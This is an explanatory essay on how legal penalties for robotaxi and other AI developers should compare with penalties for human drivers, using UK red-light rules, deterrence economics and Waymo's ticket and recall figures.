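# How Penalties for AI Developers Should Compare with Penalties for People Who Do the Same Thing

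## What would it mean for a company and a person to face equivalent penalties?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, answer customers and write software, which the law has long treated as the acts of people. When a person breaks the law in doing such work, courts, police and regulators can impose sanctions such as a fine, damages, a compulsory fix, the loss of a licence or prison. When an AI system does the same thing, the sanction usually falls on a company, which may be the developer that builds the system, the operator that runs it, or both. Lawmakers then have to decide how the company's sanction should compare with the person's. The natural answer is that the two should be equivalent, which can mean at least three different things, and a penalty that is equivalent in one sense can fall far short in another.

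Driving is the clearest case to study, because the law on human drivers is old and detailed, and driverless cars already break the same rules on the same roads. In May 2026 a motorist in Dallas, Texas, filmed a robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself) belonging to the American company Waymo as it ran a red light at Irving Boulevard and Inwood Road, Dallas Express reported in *Waymo Self-Driving Car Red Light Violation Caught On Camera In Dallas* (2026). Other drivers avoided the car and nobody was hurt. Waymo told the local station FOX 4 that the light was "heavily dimmed" when seen from the right-turn lane, and that it was taking steps to deal with the problem (*Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*).

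*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the city's first robotaxis, which the British company Wayve supplies to Uber, run on private hire licences that require a human driver. A separate permit for driverless services had existed since May, but nobody had used it. As of September 2026, a driverless taxi running a red light was therefore still hypothetical in Britain, whereas human drivers run red lights every day and face a published fine.

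### What the law does to the driver

A British motorist who fails to stop at a red light usually pays £100 and gets three penalty points, according to the motoring organisation RAC. Avon and Somerset Police's *Fixed penalties* explains that the police offer this as a fixed penalty, which the motorist has 28 days to pay and can settle without a trial. Most forces also offer educational courses. The offence, coded TS10 in the government's *Penalty points (endorsements)*, stays on the driving record for four years. In court, the same offence can bring a fine of up to £1,000, three points and a ban, according to The Highway Code's *Annex 5. Penalties*. Such bans usually last between a week and a few months.

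The fine is probably the lesser part of the penalty, because points add up. A driver who reaches 12 within three years, which takes four red lights, must lose the licence for at least six months. Someone who passed the test less than two years ago loses the licence at six points, or two red lights, and has to start again as a learner. Few people get that far. In 2024, 19,734 motorists received points for traffic-signal offences, according to licensing agency figures in GB News' *Motorists face £1,000 fines and penalty points for common driving offences*. Separate figures in GB News' *Thousands of drivers caught breaking major traffic rules* show 54 drivers with three red-light offences and seven with four.

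The penalties are much heavier if the driver kills someone. Causing death by dangerous driving carries up to life imprisonment, an unlimited fine and a driving ban of at least five years. Causing death by careless driving is a separate, lesser offence. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver", and dangerous if it falls far below that standard and creates an obvious danger. Two drivers who make the same mistake at the same junction can therefore face either a £100 penalty or a trial, depending on whether a pedestrian happened to be crossing.

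All of this assumes that the car has a driver. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, reviewed 71 road traffic offences in the background papers to *Automated Vehicles*, their consultation on driverless cars. Some offences apply to anyone who "uses" a vehicle, which can include an employer or an owner riding as a passenger. The duty to obey traffic signals applies only to the person driving or propelling the vehicle, so, in the Commissions' words, "only a driver is liable for going through a red light". Courts have tended to assume that a driver is someone behind the wheel working the controls. The Commissions also doubted that a customer who summons a driverless car with an app would count even as a user, and they thought the licensed operator should have duties such as insurance. Under the ordinary rules, the Dallas manoeuvre would be an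 offence on a British street, but nobody would be liable for it. Parliament responded with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a company responsible in the driver's place and gives regulators a different set of sanctions to use against it.

### What those sanctions are for

The Highway Code describes points as a system "intended to deter" unsafe driving. The Department for Transport gave more purposes in *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026), which opened a review of those offences. The department wants penalties that deter and that fit the harm caused, it wants the most serious offenders off the road, and it observes that road users, "not unreasonably", want to see law-breaking dealt with. It leaves out compensation for victims because another part of the law handles that. A penalty for running a red light therefore serves several purposes, and some of them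 apply to a company better than others.

Rules on compensation are the easiest to apply to companies in the same way as to people. When a driver injures someone on a British road, the victim's compensation comes from the third-party insurance that every vehicle must have, not from the driver's fine. A company can buy insurance or pay claims itself, and it will often be better able to pay than a private driver. Compensation also matters when comparing total penalties, because a company that has to compensate the people it injures already has a reason to avoid injuring them, even without a fine.

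Companies respond to costs, so a fine can deter them as it deters people if it is large enough to notice. But the motorist who pays the £100 is the same person who will approach the next amber light. In a company, the fine comes out of one budget, another office decided to release the software, and the engineers who could correct the fault may never hear about the penalty. Penalty points have no effect on a company unless a law gives it a licence that can carry them.

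The aim of removing dangerous drivers is harder to translate into a penalty for a company. According to the government's Road Safety Strategy, as quoted in the trade publication TransportXtra, points, bans and vehicle seizure together encourage better behaviour and, "when necessary", take the worst offenders off the road. A ban on one person removes one driver, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet generally share their software, and so in a sense they share a driver. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026 because its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a fleet of that size held a single British licence under the ordinary points rules, four red-light offences in three years would ban every car, although that is one offence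 for every 3,366 years of driving by a single car. If each car had its own licence instead, a fault present in all 4,488 could produce thousands of red-light offences before any one car reached 12 points.

The recall also suggests that a company can sometimes correct dangerous behaviour in thousands of vehicles at once by changing its software, which is impossible with human drivers. For a fleet, a compulsory fix may be the closest thing to a driving ban, since it removes the dangerous behaviour while leaving the vehicles on the road.

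Blame is the part of a person's punishment with the weakest equivalent for a company. A criminal conviction is a public judgment that somebody did wrong, and for serious offences it usually depends on *mens rea*, the guilty mind that the prosecution must prove. The law can sometimes attribute a guilty mind to a company. For instance, it is an offence to cause another person to drive uninsured, and the Law Commissions note that a company commits it only if someone exercising "a directing mind" over its affairs knew the facts. That approach suits a haulage firm whose boss sends out an uninsured lorry, but not software that misjudges a dim signal at one junction, a fault that perhaps no one at the company knew about. Police have also faced the simpler problem of having no driver to cite. Futurism reported that a dispatch record ended "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER" after a driverless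 Waymo in Phoenix, Arizona, went the wrong way through roadworks and ran a red light in 2024.

Regulators often avoid the problem by using a civil penalty, which a company must pay on a regulator's order without being convicted of a crime. A civil penalty is quicker to impose than a criminal one and can be very large. Whether the lack of a conviction matters depends on how far one thinks punishment is meant to condemn, and people who agree about road safety can disagree about that.

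### Three meanings of "equivalent"

DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, says driverless cars and human drivers face "two different legal realities". Closing this gap could mean holding both to the same standard of conduct, imposing the same financial penalty for each breach, or setting penalties that have the same effect on behaviour.

Under the same standard, whatever counts as a breach for a person counts as a breach for the company. This looks simple for red lights because the rule is close to strict liability, so a driver who crosses the line on red commits an offence even if they were careful. RAC lists only two defences, proof that the car did not go through on red and proof of a defect in the light or its signage, though a court may also consider special reasons. Pulling forward to let an ambulance through is unlikely to count. If a British signal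 were as dim as Waymo described, and the dimness amounted to a defect, a motorist could avoid a penalty, and the company should too. If the light were merely awkward to see, both would be liable.

Rules that depend on care are harder to apply equally. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A human driver takes care mostly in the seconds before a junction, whereas a developer takes care months earlier, in design and testing. A court could find that the car drove worse than any competent person would have and also that the company had tested it thoroughly. Holding the company and a person to "the same standard" doesn't settle which finding should decide the case, or how large the penalty should be once there is a breach.

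Fining the company the same £100 as the motorist is the easiest version to explain to the public, but a company that pays £100 and takes no points is punished more lightly than the person, for whom the threat to the licence may matter more than the fine. Making up the difference means putting a cash value on three points. Those points matter far more to a delivery driver who already has nine than to a retired person who drives on Sundays, so there is no single human penalty to copy.

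If equivalent penalties are those with the same effect, the company's penalty should give it as strong an incentive to stop at red lights as the ordinary penalty gives a person. A motorist avoids the offence by braking and waiting a minute, and £100 with three points seems to be enough to persuade most people to do that. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company could stop its cars missing dim signals for £300,000, and that without the repair its fleet would be caught 200 times a year. At £100 a time, it would pay £60,000 in fines over three years. A company that considered only fines would leave the fault alone unless each fine exceeded £500, the point at which the repair would pay for itself within that period. But companies also consider other losses. If frightened passengers, injury claims and a recall would together cost more than £300,000, the company will make the repair anyway,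 and no fine is needed. On this meaning, the company's penalty can rightly be several times the motorist's or well below it, depending on facts about the business that are not in any table of offences.

Such a calculation should use the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. Economists have a formula for how large a fine has to be when some breaches go unnoticed. If the dim-signal fault would go on to cause £1 million of injuries, a £300,000 repair is worth making. Fines too small to prompt that repair are a case of underdeterrence, in which expected sanctions are too low to make a party take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. If each fine were £100,000, the company might instead have its cars creep up to every green light, spend millions trying to eliminate the last rare errors, or withdraw from a city where it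 was doing some good. That is overdeterrence, in which expected sanctions are so high that a party takes wasteful precautions or gives up a worthwhile activity. When overdeterrence stops or delays lawful and useful conduct, such as the release of a safer product, it is called a chilling effect. Britain recorded 1,602 road deaths in 2024, and if a driverless car were safer than the drivers it replaced, keeping it off the roads would leave some such deaths unprevented.

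Penalties can also affect both how carefully someone does something (the care level) and how much of it they do (the activity level). A fine mainly affects a motorist's care, while a ban stops them driving for as long as it lasts. If a robotaxi company tripled its driving by buying more cars and took the same care, it would run three times as many red lights. With a fixed fine per breach, its total fines would also triple, even though each journey was as safe as before. Whether that is fair depends on whether the law is meant to judge each journey or the total danger the company creates on the road. The question seldom arises for individual motorists, because one person can drive only so many miles.

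The three meanings differ most when the car that runs the light kills someone. Under the same standard, the court asks whether the car drove far below the level of a competent and careful driver. Matching the sum gives almost no guidance, because the maximum penalty for a human driver is life imprisonment, which a company cannot serve. A prompt software repair and a moderate fine might achieve the same effect, if they were enough to prevent the next death. The victim's family, knowing how human drivers are punished, would be unlikely to call that equivalent.

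## How large must a penalty be to deter?

For a company's penalty to have the same effect as a motorist's, it must be the right size, and economists have a standard method for working that out. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described most of the method in 1789. According to *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), scholars then largely neglected the subject until the American economist Gary Becker published an article on it in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that article, treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. It argues that offenders need not have different motives from everybody else, because different costs and benefits are enough to explain what they do. Becker meant this to cover traffic violations and tax evasion as well as murder.

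### From Becker's model to a fine

In the simplest version of the model, a person compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected sanction. Suppose running a red light saves a driver a minute, which she values at 25p, the police catch one breach in fifty, and the fine is £100. The expected sanction is £2, so the driver waits. In symbols, a person breaks the rule when g > p × f, where g is the gain, p is the chance of a penalty and f is the fine.

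This version assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning that they regard a certain loss of £2 and a one-in-fifty chance of losing £100 as equally bad. Becker's full version drops that assumption and uses utility, the satisfaction a person gets from an outcome. The expected utility of an offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is everything the offence brings in and f can be the cash equivalent of a ban or a prison term. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive, but one may have a larger effect than the other.

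Becker also asked how much deterrence is worth paying for. Enough police and harsh enough punishments could stop nearly all offences, but police, courts and prisons cost money. He therefore looked for the combination of p and f that minimised the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Fines add less to this total than prison does, because the money an offender loses goes to somebody else, whereas a prison term hurts the offender and also costs taxpayers money.

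If the chance of a penalty, p, is fixed, the right fine, f, can be calculated from the harm, h. Society gains from a violation only if the violator's benefit is larger than the harm, and people will make that comparison for themselves if their expected fine, p × f, equals h. The fine should therefore be h/p. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) applied the same reasoning to the extra sums that American courts sometimes award on top of compensation. It argued that courts should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, because an injurer who always pays for the full harm already has the right incentive.

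Running a red light is an example, using invented figures. If one in 4,000 breaches leads to a collision, and a collision costs other people £2 million on average, each breach causes £500 of expected harm. If police and cameras detect 2% of breaches, the fine should be £500 divided by 0.02, or £25,000. If the vehicle records its own driving and the regulator sees the records, so that 90% of breaches bring a penalty, the fine should be about £556. The first fine is 45 times the second, although the expected harm is the same.

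Britain's fixed penalty of £100 is well below both. It gives an expected sanction of £2 at 2% detection and £90 at 90%, and even if the police caught every breach, it would cover only a fifth of the harm. The court maximum of £1,000 is more than enough at 90% detection, but at 2% the expected sanction is only £20. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the fine should also include what it costs the authorities to impose it, though at £50 a case that would only raise the £556 to £606.

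A 2% chance of a £25,000 fine and a 90% chance of a £556 fine have about the same expected value, so a government might prefer the first because it needs fewer cameras. Becker showed that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the punishment to compensate. He thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. Modern traffic law doesn't do this, and Polinsky and Shavell suggest some possible reasons. Many people dislike risk, so a small chance of a ruinous fine makes them worse off than its expected value implies. People also think it unfair to punish a minor act very heavily. If fairness limits the fine for running a red light to a few hundred pounds, deterrence has to come from something other than a larger fine.

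### Why £100 can be enough for a motorist

Part of the answer is that running a red light is worth very little to most drivers. The h/p formula sets a fine large enough to deter anyone who gains less than £500, but for a driver who would save 25p, an expected fine of £2 is eight times the gain. The fine is too small only for drivers in an unusual hurry, such as one about to miss a flight, who might value the minute saved at £50.

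That driver still has other reasons to stop, most obviously the risk of being injured. Suppose they value avoiding that risk at £100 per breach, and that three points and a higher insurance premium would cost them the equivalent of £2,000, which adds £40 at 2% detection. The £2 expected fine brings the total to £142, which is well above the £50 gain, but the fine makes up only about 1.4% of that total.

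Shame adds to this, though it is harder to put a money value on. Polinsky and Shavell say social norms partly substitute for law enforcement, because people feel guilty when they break a moral rule and dislike the disapproval of anyone who sees them. A driver who runs a red light outside a school may care more about the parents watching than about the £100 fine. But norms can't fully replace enforcement, they say, because the gain from breaking a rule sometimes outweighs the guilt and often nobody is watching.

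Parliament never had to choose a fine large enough to deter a driver who faced no other pressure. The £100 fine adds little to the other deterrents human drivers face, and a lawmaker who copies it into a rule for driverless cars leaves those deterrents out. If nobody is in the driving seat, nobody at the company risks injury when the car crosses the line. No individual loses a licence, and the engineers are unlikely to be there to face other motorists' anger. If 2% of breaches are detected, the expected cost per breach is £142 for the person but £2 for the company.

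The company also has other losses to consider, such as injury claims, and it is debatable whether to subtract these from the fine. In *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, Cooter (2000) asks whether a court should reduce a $100 judgment to $75 if a boycott already costs the wrongdoer $25. On a pure deterrence view it should, as long as the boycott is reliable. In the red-light example, if the company will certainly pay £400 of the £500 expected harm in compensation, the fine only has to account for the other £100. At 90% detection, the fine would be about £111, very close to the human one.

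The copied £100 fine could therefore be about right for a company that records nearly every breach and pays for nearly all the harm it does. Victims of a robotaxi collision will usually know whose car hit them, which makes claims easier to bring. But if only 2% of breaches were detected and compensation stayed the same, the fine would have to be £5,000. A company that could not pay its victims would need different treatment, and this problem is more serious for some AI developers outside driving.

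### Charging for the harm or taking away the gain

Regulators sometimes base a penalty on what the offender gained. In the earlier example of the fleet that missed dim signals, a £300,000 repair would prevent £1 million of injuries. A penalty of slightly more than £300,000, if it were certain, would remove the reason to leave the fault unrepaired, and the regulator would not have to put a price on the injuries.

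Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that if the penalty equals the estimated gain, even a small underestimate makes the breach profitable, however great the harm. If a repair costs £300,000 and the regulator estimates £270,000, the company is £30,000 better off not doing it, whether the resulting injuries come to £1 million or £100 million. If the regulator instead bases the penalty on harm of £1 million and underestimates it by 40%, the penalty is £600,000, still twice the cost of the repair.

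To see how much courts' errors could matter, Polinsky and Shavell imagined a million people whose possible gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. They assumed that courts penalised only acts whose harm appeared to exceed the gain, and that courts could misjudge either by up to $1. Penalties based on gain left society 32% worse off than perfect enforcement would, while penalties based on harm left it less than 1% worse off. When they let the error about harm grow to $25 and kept the error about gain at $1, the losses were 35% for penalties based on gain and 4% for penalties based on harm.

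These results were calculated for an invented population, and they hold only if the penalty is no larger than the estimated gain. A regulator can protect itself by setting the penalty above the estimate. American racketeering law, which they cite, allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits. At double the estimate, the regulator in the repair example would have charged £540,000 and secured the repair.

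Taking the gain makes most sense when society gives that gain no weight. Polinsky and Shavell mention depriving people of illicit gains from malicious acts as a separate reason for punitive damages. A robotaxi company might, for example, deliberately set its cars to run lights that had just turned red, because quicker journeys brought in £2 million of extra fares. If this led to 2,000 breaches that each did £500 of harm, a fine based on the harm would be £1 million and would leave the company £1 million ahead. Under the formula, that would be a good result, since the gain was bigger than the harm. Few people would agree, and a fine that took the whole £2 million would be closer to what they want. Taking the gain would work badly for honest mistakes, though, because a company that always forfeits its gain has no reason to take worthwhile risks.

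### A price or a prohibition

The robotaxi company in that example treated the penalty as the price of running a red light. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) draws a distinction that explains why this seems wrong. A price is what someone pays to do something the law permits, whereas a sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids. A council that charges for parking is content for people to park all day if they pay, but a court that fines a drunk driver is not giving them permission to drive drunk again for the same fine.

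When the law sets a price, the cost rises gradually with the amount of harm, whereas a sanction makes the cost jump at the line between legal and illegal, which helps keep people on the right side of it. According to Living Economics' summary of Cooter's article, the exact size of a sanction is perhaps less important than putting the line in the right place, since most people obey a reasonable rule with a reasonable penalty. Prices are useful when some people can comply cheaply and others can't, because those with good reason to go ahead can pay to do so.

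Craswell (1999) argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that if people can be certain of avoiding a penalty by obeying a clear rule, the penalty could in theory be infinite without deterring anything worthwhile. But if some chance of liability remains whatever they do, each increase in the penalty makes them spend more on avoiding it, and a large enough penalty overdeters.

A motorist who pays attention can nearly always obey a red light. But if a company operates thousands of self-driving cars, its software will run some red lights however much the company spends on testing. A fine for each breach therefore works partly as a price for driving in the city. It should roughly match the harm, since a very large fine would penalise companies for errors they could not have prevented at a sensible cost. If a company deliberately runs red lights, the penalty can safely be much larger than the harm, because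 the company can comply by changing its decision.

Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, asks why the law should forbid anything when it could permit everything and charge for the consequences. Part of his answer is that courts express anger and indignation through punishment, which signals commitment and shows people what to expect of one another. Charges that raised the same money would not send that message. It is hard to say how much this matters for a company, whose managers may care a great deal about being called lawbreakers or may treat the fine as an operating cost.

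A fine can increase the behaviour it penalises. In an experiment published by Gneezy and Rustichini in 2000, day-care centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The simplest version of Becker's model predicts the opposite, because the fine made being late more expensive. The usual explanation is that parents had previously felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned the extra care into a service they could buy.

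Running a red light was already illegal, with a published penalty, so a fine for driverless cars would not turn a favour into a purchase as the day-care fine did. A fine would also remove less guilt from a company than from a parent who knows the teacher by name. But the day-care result matters for the company's employees, because engineers who see a red-light breach as a serious failure might come to see it as a £100 expense, especially if the company's accounts list it that way.

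### The chance of a penalty and its size

Offenders seem to care more about the chance of being punished than about the size of the punishment, although under the h/p formula doubling the fine makes up for halving the chance of paying it. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly thought so. He also cited two studies of seven serious crimes in American states, in which a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment both went with fewer offences, but the chance usually had the larger effect. Within his theory, this can only mean that offenders like risk, since someone who dislikes risk would fear the rare £25,000 fine more than the frequent £556 one.

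The American criminologist Daniel Nagin has reviewed the later evidence twice. The US National Institute of Justice, a government research agency, summarised his 2013 essay in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, states more precisely that the certainty of apprehension is what deters, and that the severity of what follows matters less. That review covered work since the 1960s and five leading studies from the previous two decades, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*. Nagin found the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent" than the evidence for severity.

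One explanation doesn't depend on criminals liking risk. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, which includes the institute, says heavier punishments work badly partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. If most motorists don't know whether the fine for running a red light is £100 or £200, raising it to £200 would not do much, but a camera is easier to notice.

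This explanation fits companies badly. A robotaxi operator has lawyers who read the penalties, and if its cars keep records, it can know how often they run red lights and how often it is fined. I would therefore expect raising penalties to deter a company more than a burglar, though the research Nagin reviewed was about crime by people and did not test this.

Certainty has another advantage for a fleet, because the company and the regulator learn from every detected breach where something is going wrong. If the fleet's cars misjudge the same dim signal fifty times, one fine looks like bad luck, but forty-five fines at the same junction would point to the fault.

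### How far the assumptions hold

The formula needs a figure for the harm, and the £500 in the red-light example rests on two guesses. If one breach in 2,000 led to a collision, the harm would be £1,000 and the fine at 90% detection would be £1,111. If one in 8,000 did, the harm would be £250 and the fine £278. The true rate for human drivers is hard to find because most harmless breaches leave no record. Some breaches are also much more dangerous than others, such as driving through a crowd three seconds late compared with crossing an empty junction half a second late.

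The law can avoid estimating the risk by waiting for a collision and charging for the actual damage. Polinsky and Shavell compare penalties for dangerous acts with penalties for the harm itself, and find that either can give the right incentive in principle. The penalty for the act can be far smaller, £500 rather than £2 million in the example, which helps when the offender has limited assets. The penalty for harm is better when nobody can say how dangerous the act was. Britain uses both for motorists, with a fixed penalty for running a red light and a prosecution if somebody dies.

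The chance of a penalty is just as uncertain, but this matters much less when detection is high. If the true chance is 1% rather than 2%, the correct fine rises from £25,000 to £50,000. If it is 80% rather than 90%, the fine rises from £556 to £625. Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence also weakens when the authorities let off a guilty party or penalise an innocent one, since a company that may be fined even if it obeys gains less by obeying. If the authorities wrongly cleared 10% of the breaches they detected and wrongly penalised 5% of the lawful crossings they investigated, the £556 fine would have to rise to about £654 to have the same effect.

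Craswell's more basic objection is that the chance of a penalty often depends on how well the offender behaves. In his example, a firm has a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, and it can change its operations so that the leak would do only $5 million. The change reduces expected harm by $10,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. If courts hold the firm liable for one leak in four whatever it does, the change saves it only $2,500 in expected damages, and courts should multiply damages by four. But a more careful firm may also be less likely to lose in court, which gives it another incentive to make the change.

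| Chance of liability after the firm makes the change | Saving to the firm with ordinary damages | Multiplier that makes the saving $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no different from before) | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

In the last row, ordinary compensation already deters too much. For driverless cars, whether the simple formula works depends on how regulators find out about breaches. If automatic records reveal the same share of every company's breaches, the chance of a penalty doesn't change with care, and the formula works. If regulators rely on complaints and passing police officers, a car that crosses slightly late will attract less attention than one that drives straight through, and dividing the harm by the average chance of a penalty could make the fine too high.

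The model also assumes that somebody makes a choice. A motorist who misses a light while arguing with a passenger has not compared £2 with anything, and the fine can only influence earlier decisions, such as whether to keep talking. A company may be closer to Becker's offender, because although nobody there decides to run a particular light, people do decide how much to spend on testing the cars' response to signals in poor visibility, and they can calculate the costs. Whether a fine enters that calculation depends on its size next to the fleet's other costs and on which people inside the company bear it.

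The 90% detection rate also assumes that the company passes its cars' records of breaches to the regulator. Polinsky and Shavell suggest lower fines for offenders who report themselves. With a £25,000 fine and a 2% chance of discovery, a company expects to pay £500 for each breach it conceals, so it would do better to report it if the fine for a reported breach were £495. The regulator would save the cost of an investigation and hear about the fault sooner, with almost no loss of deterrence. But if the fine for a concealed breach were the motorist's £100, a company would expect to pay £2 for staying silent, and the fine for a reported breach would have to be lower than that.

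## Why do fines set for drivers weigh so little on a fleet?

Motorists have several reasons besides fines to obey the law. A robotaxi has nobody from the company in the driving seat, and the company usually has no licence at stake, so a fine has to make up for those missing pressures. But a fine that Parliament set for drivers may cost the company less than obeying the law, even if it pays for nearly every breach.

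### One repair for a thousand cars

Suppose a company's 1,000 self-driving cars run 10,000 red lights a year, mostly at dim or awkwardly placed signals. If each breach causes £500 of expected harm, the fleet causes £5 million of expected harm a year. The company could stop the breaches by changing its software, which would cost £2 million a year, so the change is plainly worth making.

At 90% detection, the company would be fined for 9,000 breaches. If each fine were the motorist's £100, the total would be £0.9 million, and a company that considered only fines would pay it and leave the software alone. If each fine were £556, which is the harm divided by the chance of a penalty, the total would be about £5 million, and the company would repair the software. The repair is cheaper than the fines only when each fine exceeds £222.

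The £0.9 million comes to £900 a car each year, or about £2.50 a day. A motorist who ran ten red lights a year, with a 2% chance of a fine each time, would expect to pay only £20 a year. The company pays 45 times as much per car and still has no reason to stop. But a motorist can prevent the next breach by waiting a minute, and a motorist caught nine times in a year would have lost their licence at the fourth offence. California's regulator can do roughly the same to a company by suspending its permit, but a regulator that can only issue fixed fines cannot.

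The company also makes a single choice that applies to all its cars, so the repair costs about the same for 200 cars as for 10,000, while harm and fines both grow with the fleet.

| Cars in the fleet | Harm a year | Fines a year at £100 | Fines a year at £556 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | £1m | £0.18m | £1m |
| 1,000 | £5m | £0.9m | £5m |
| 2,500 | £12.5m | £2.25m | £12.5m |
| 10,000 | £50m | £9m | £50m |

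The £2 million repair is worth making once the fleet has 400 cars, and a company fined £556 a breach would make it then. At £100 a breach, the company would wait until it had more than 2,200 cars. The motorist's fine is therefore high enough for a very large fleet with a cheap repair, but too low if the repair is more expensive. If stopping the breaches cost £20 million a year, a company with 10,000 cars would rather pay £9 million in fines, even though its cars were doing £50 million of harm.

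If injured people recovered £400 in compensation for every £500 of harm, the company with 1,000 cars would face £4 million a year in claims and would make the repair even without a fine. Small fines are most harmful where the people harmed rarely claim, such as bus passengers who wait behind a badly parked car. Most parking offences are of this kind, and cities have already fined a robotaxi company for thousands of them.

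### Waymo's parking tickets

Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, and the fines came to $957,008, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), using data from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency. In all of 2024, the company received 589 tickets and paid $65,065. The average fine barely changed, from $110 to $115.

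The cost per car is harder to work out because Waymo does not disclose how many cars it runs in the city. Gazetteer SF reported more than 800 in the wider Bay Area in August 2025, and Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reported more than 1,200 a year later. With an average of 1,000 cars over the 563 days to 17 July, the fines come to $1.70 per car per day, compared with $2.12 for 800 cars and $1.42 for 1,200. Some of those cars worked outside San Francisco, so the cost for each car in the city was higher. But if a car carried 20 paying passengers a day, an extra 8.5 cents on each fare would cover $1.70.

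Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gazetteer SF that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo" and that fines would not change its behaviour. Waymo replied that it pays tickets "like any other driver" and is working to improve where its cars stop. It pays through the city's Fleet Program, which doesn't allow participants to contest tickets. SFMTA's *Pay a Parking Ticket or Transit Citation* explains that a company in the programme receives one monthly invoice for all its vehicles. A human cab driver finds the ticket on the windscreen and knows what it was for, while someone in Waymo's accounts department could pay the invoice without looking at where the cars were ticketed.

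Wardens ticketed Waymo's cars 577 times at 85 North Point Street, near the tourist piers, or slightly more than once a day for a year and a half. They issued another 369 tickets two blocks away, outside a parking garage at 150 Beach Street. At the average fine, the tickets at those two addresses cost the company about $109,000. Electrek takes the clusters to mean that the software keeps making the same choice at particular pick-up points. A cab driver who got a few tickets at one kerb would probably start using another.

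Austin, Texas, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, which relies on city records that The Wall Street Journal obtained, reports 83 tickets totaling $9,325 since the service began in 2024. Of these, 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones, though the categories add up to slightly more than 83. The largest fine was $519, for using a space reserved for disabled drivers. Dnistran (2026), in *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem*, puts the Austin fleet at roughly 200 cars. If all 200 had been there since September 2024, the fines would come to about 7 cents per car per day. Waymo had paid $7,433 by mid-July 2026. In Austin, unlike in San Francisco, it can contest tickets it thinks are wrong.

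None of this proves that Waymo calculated the cost of a repair and chose to pay the fines instead. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, argues that "illegal parking" is a misleading name for stopping to let passengers in and out, and that San Francisco has so little legal kerb space that using it would often mean a long walk for the passenger. Perhaps the engineers tried to fix the problem on North Point Street and failed, or perhaps nobody looked at it. The 577 tickets are consistent with all of these explanations.

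Tickets are also a poor measure of harm. A car that blocks a bike lane for an hour can get the same fine as one that pauses there for twenty seconds, though the first is much worse for cyclists. No one outside the company knows how many illegal stops the wardens missed, so outsiders can't work out the expected fine per illegal stop.

Electrek attributes the rising count to Waymo's growth, which explains it only partly. The yearly rate of tickets in 2026 was about thirteen times the 2024 total, while the number of cars rose from about 300, according to Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024*, to about 1,200 across a larger area. Each car may have made more trips, or wardens may have started looking out for them. Waymo also receives a small share of the city's parking tickets. Heise's *Waymo* reports that San Francisco issued about 1.2 million, worth almost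 $119 million, in 2024, so the 4,178 that Waymo received in 2025 would be about 0.35% of a normal year's total.

### New York's discount for delivery fleets

Delivery companies ran up fines on a much larger scale long before robotaxis existed. New York City's Stipulated Fine Program lets companies that make deliveries or service calls pay a reduced, fixed sum for each ticket if they give up the right to a hearing. According to the New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025), participants received 729,267 tickets in the year to June 2025. The city took $14.9 million off the $67.9 million in fines, cutting the average ticket from $93 to $73.

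The city argues that companies would have got the same reduction by contesting their tickets. In Streetsblog New York City's *A 'Fine' Mess* (2024), a department spokesman gave the example of a $100 fine that judges dismiss in 15% of hearings, which the programme would reduce to $85. The discount in the year to June 2025 was 21.96%, and companies that contested tickets had the disputed fines cut by 22.24%. The New York City Department of Finance's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, which extended the discount in 2026 to large batches of past tickets, therefore denies that the programme gives anyone more reason to park illegally.

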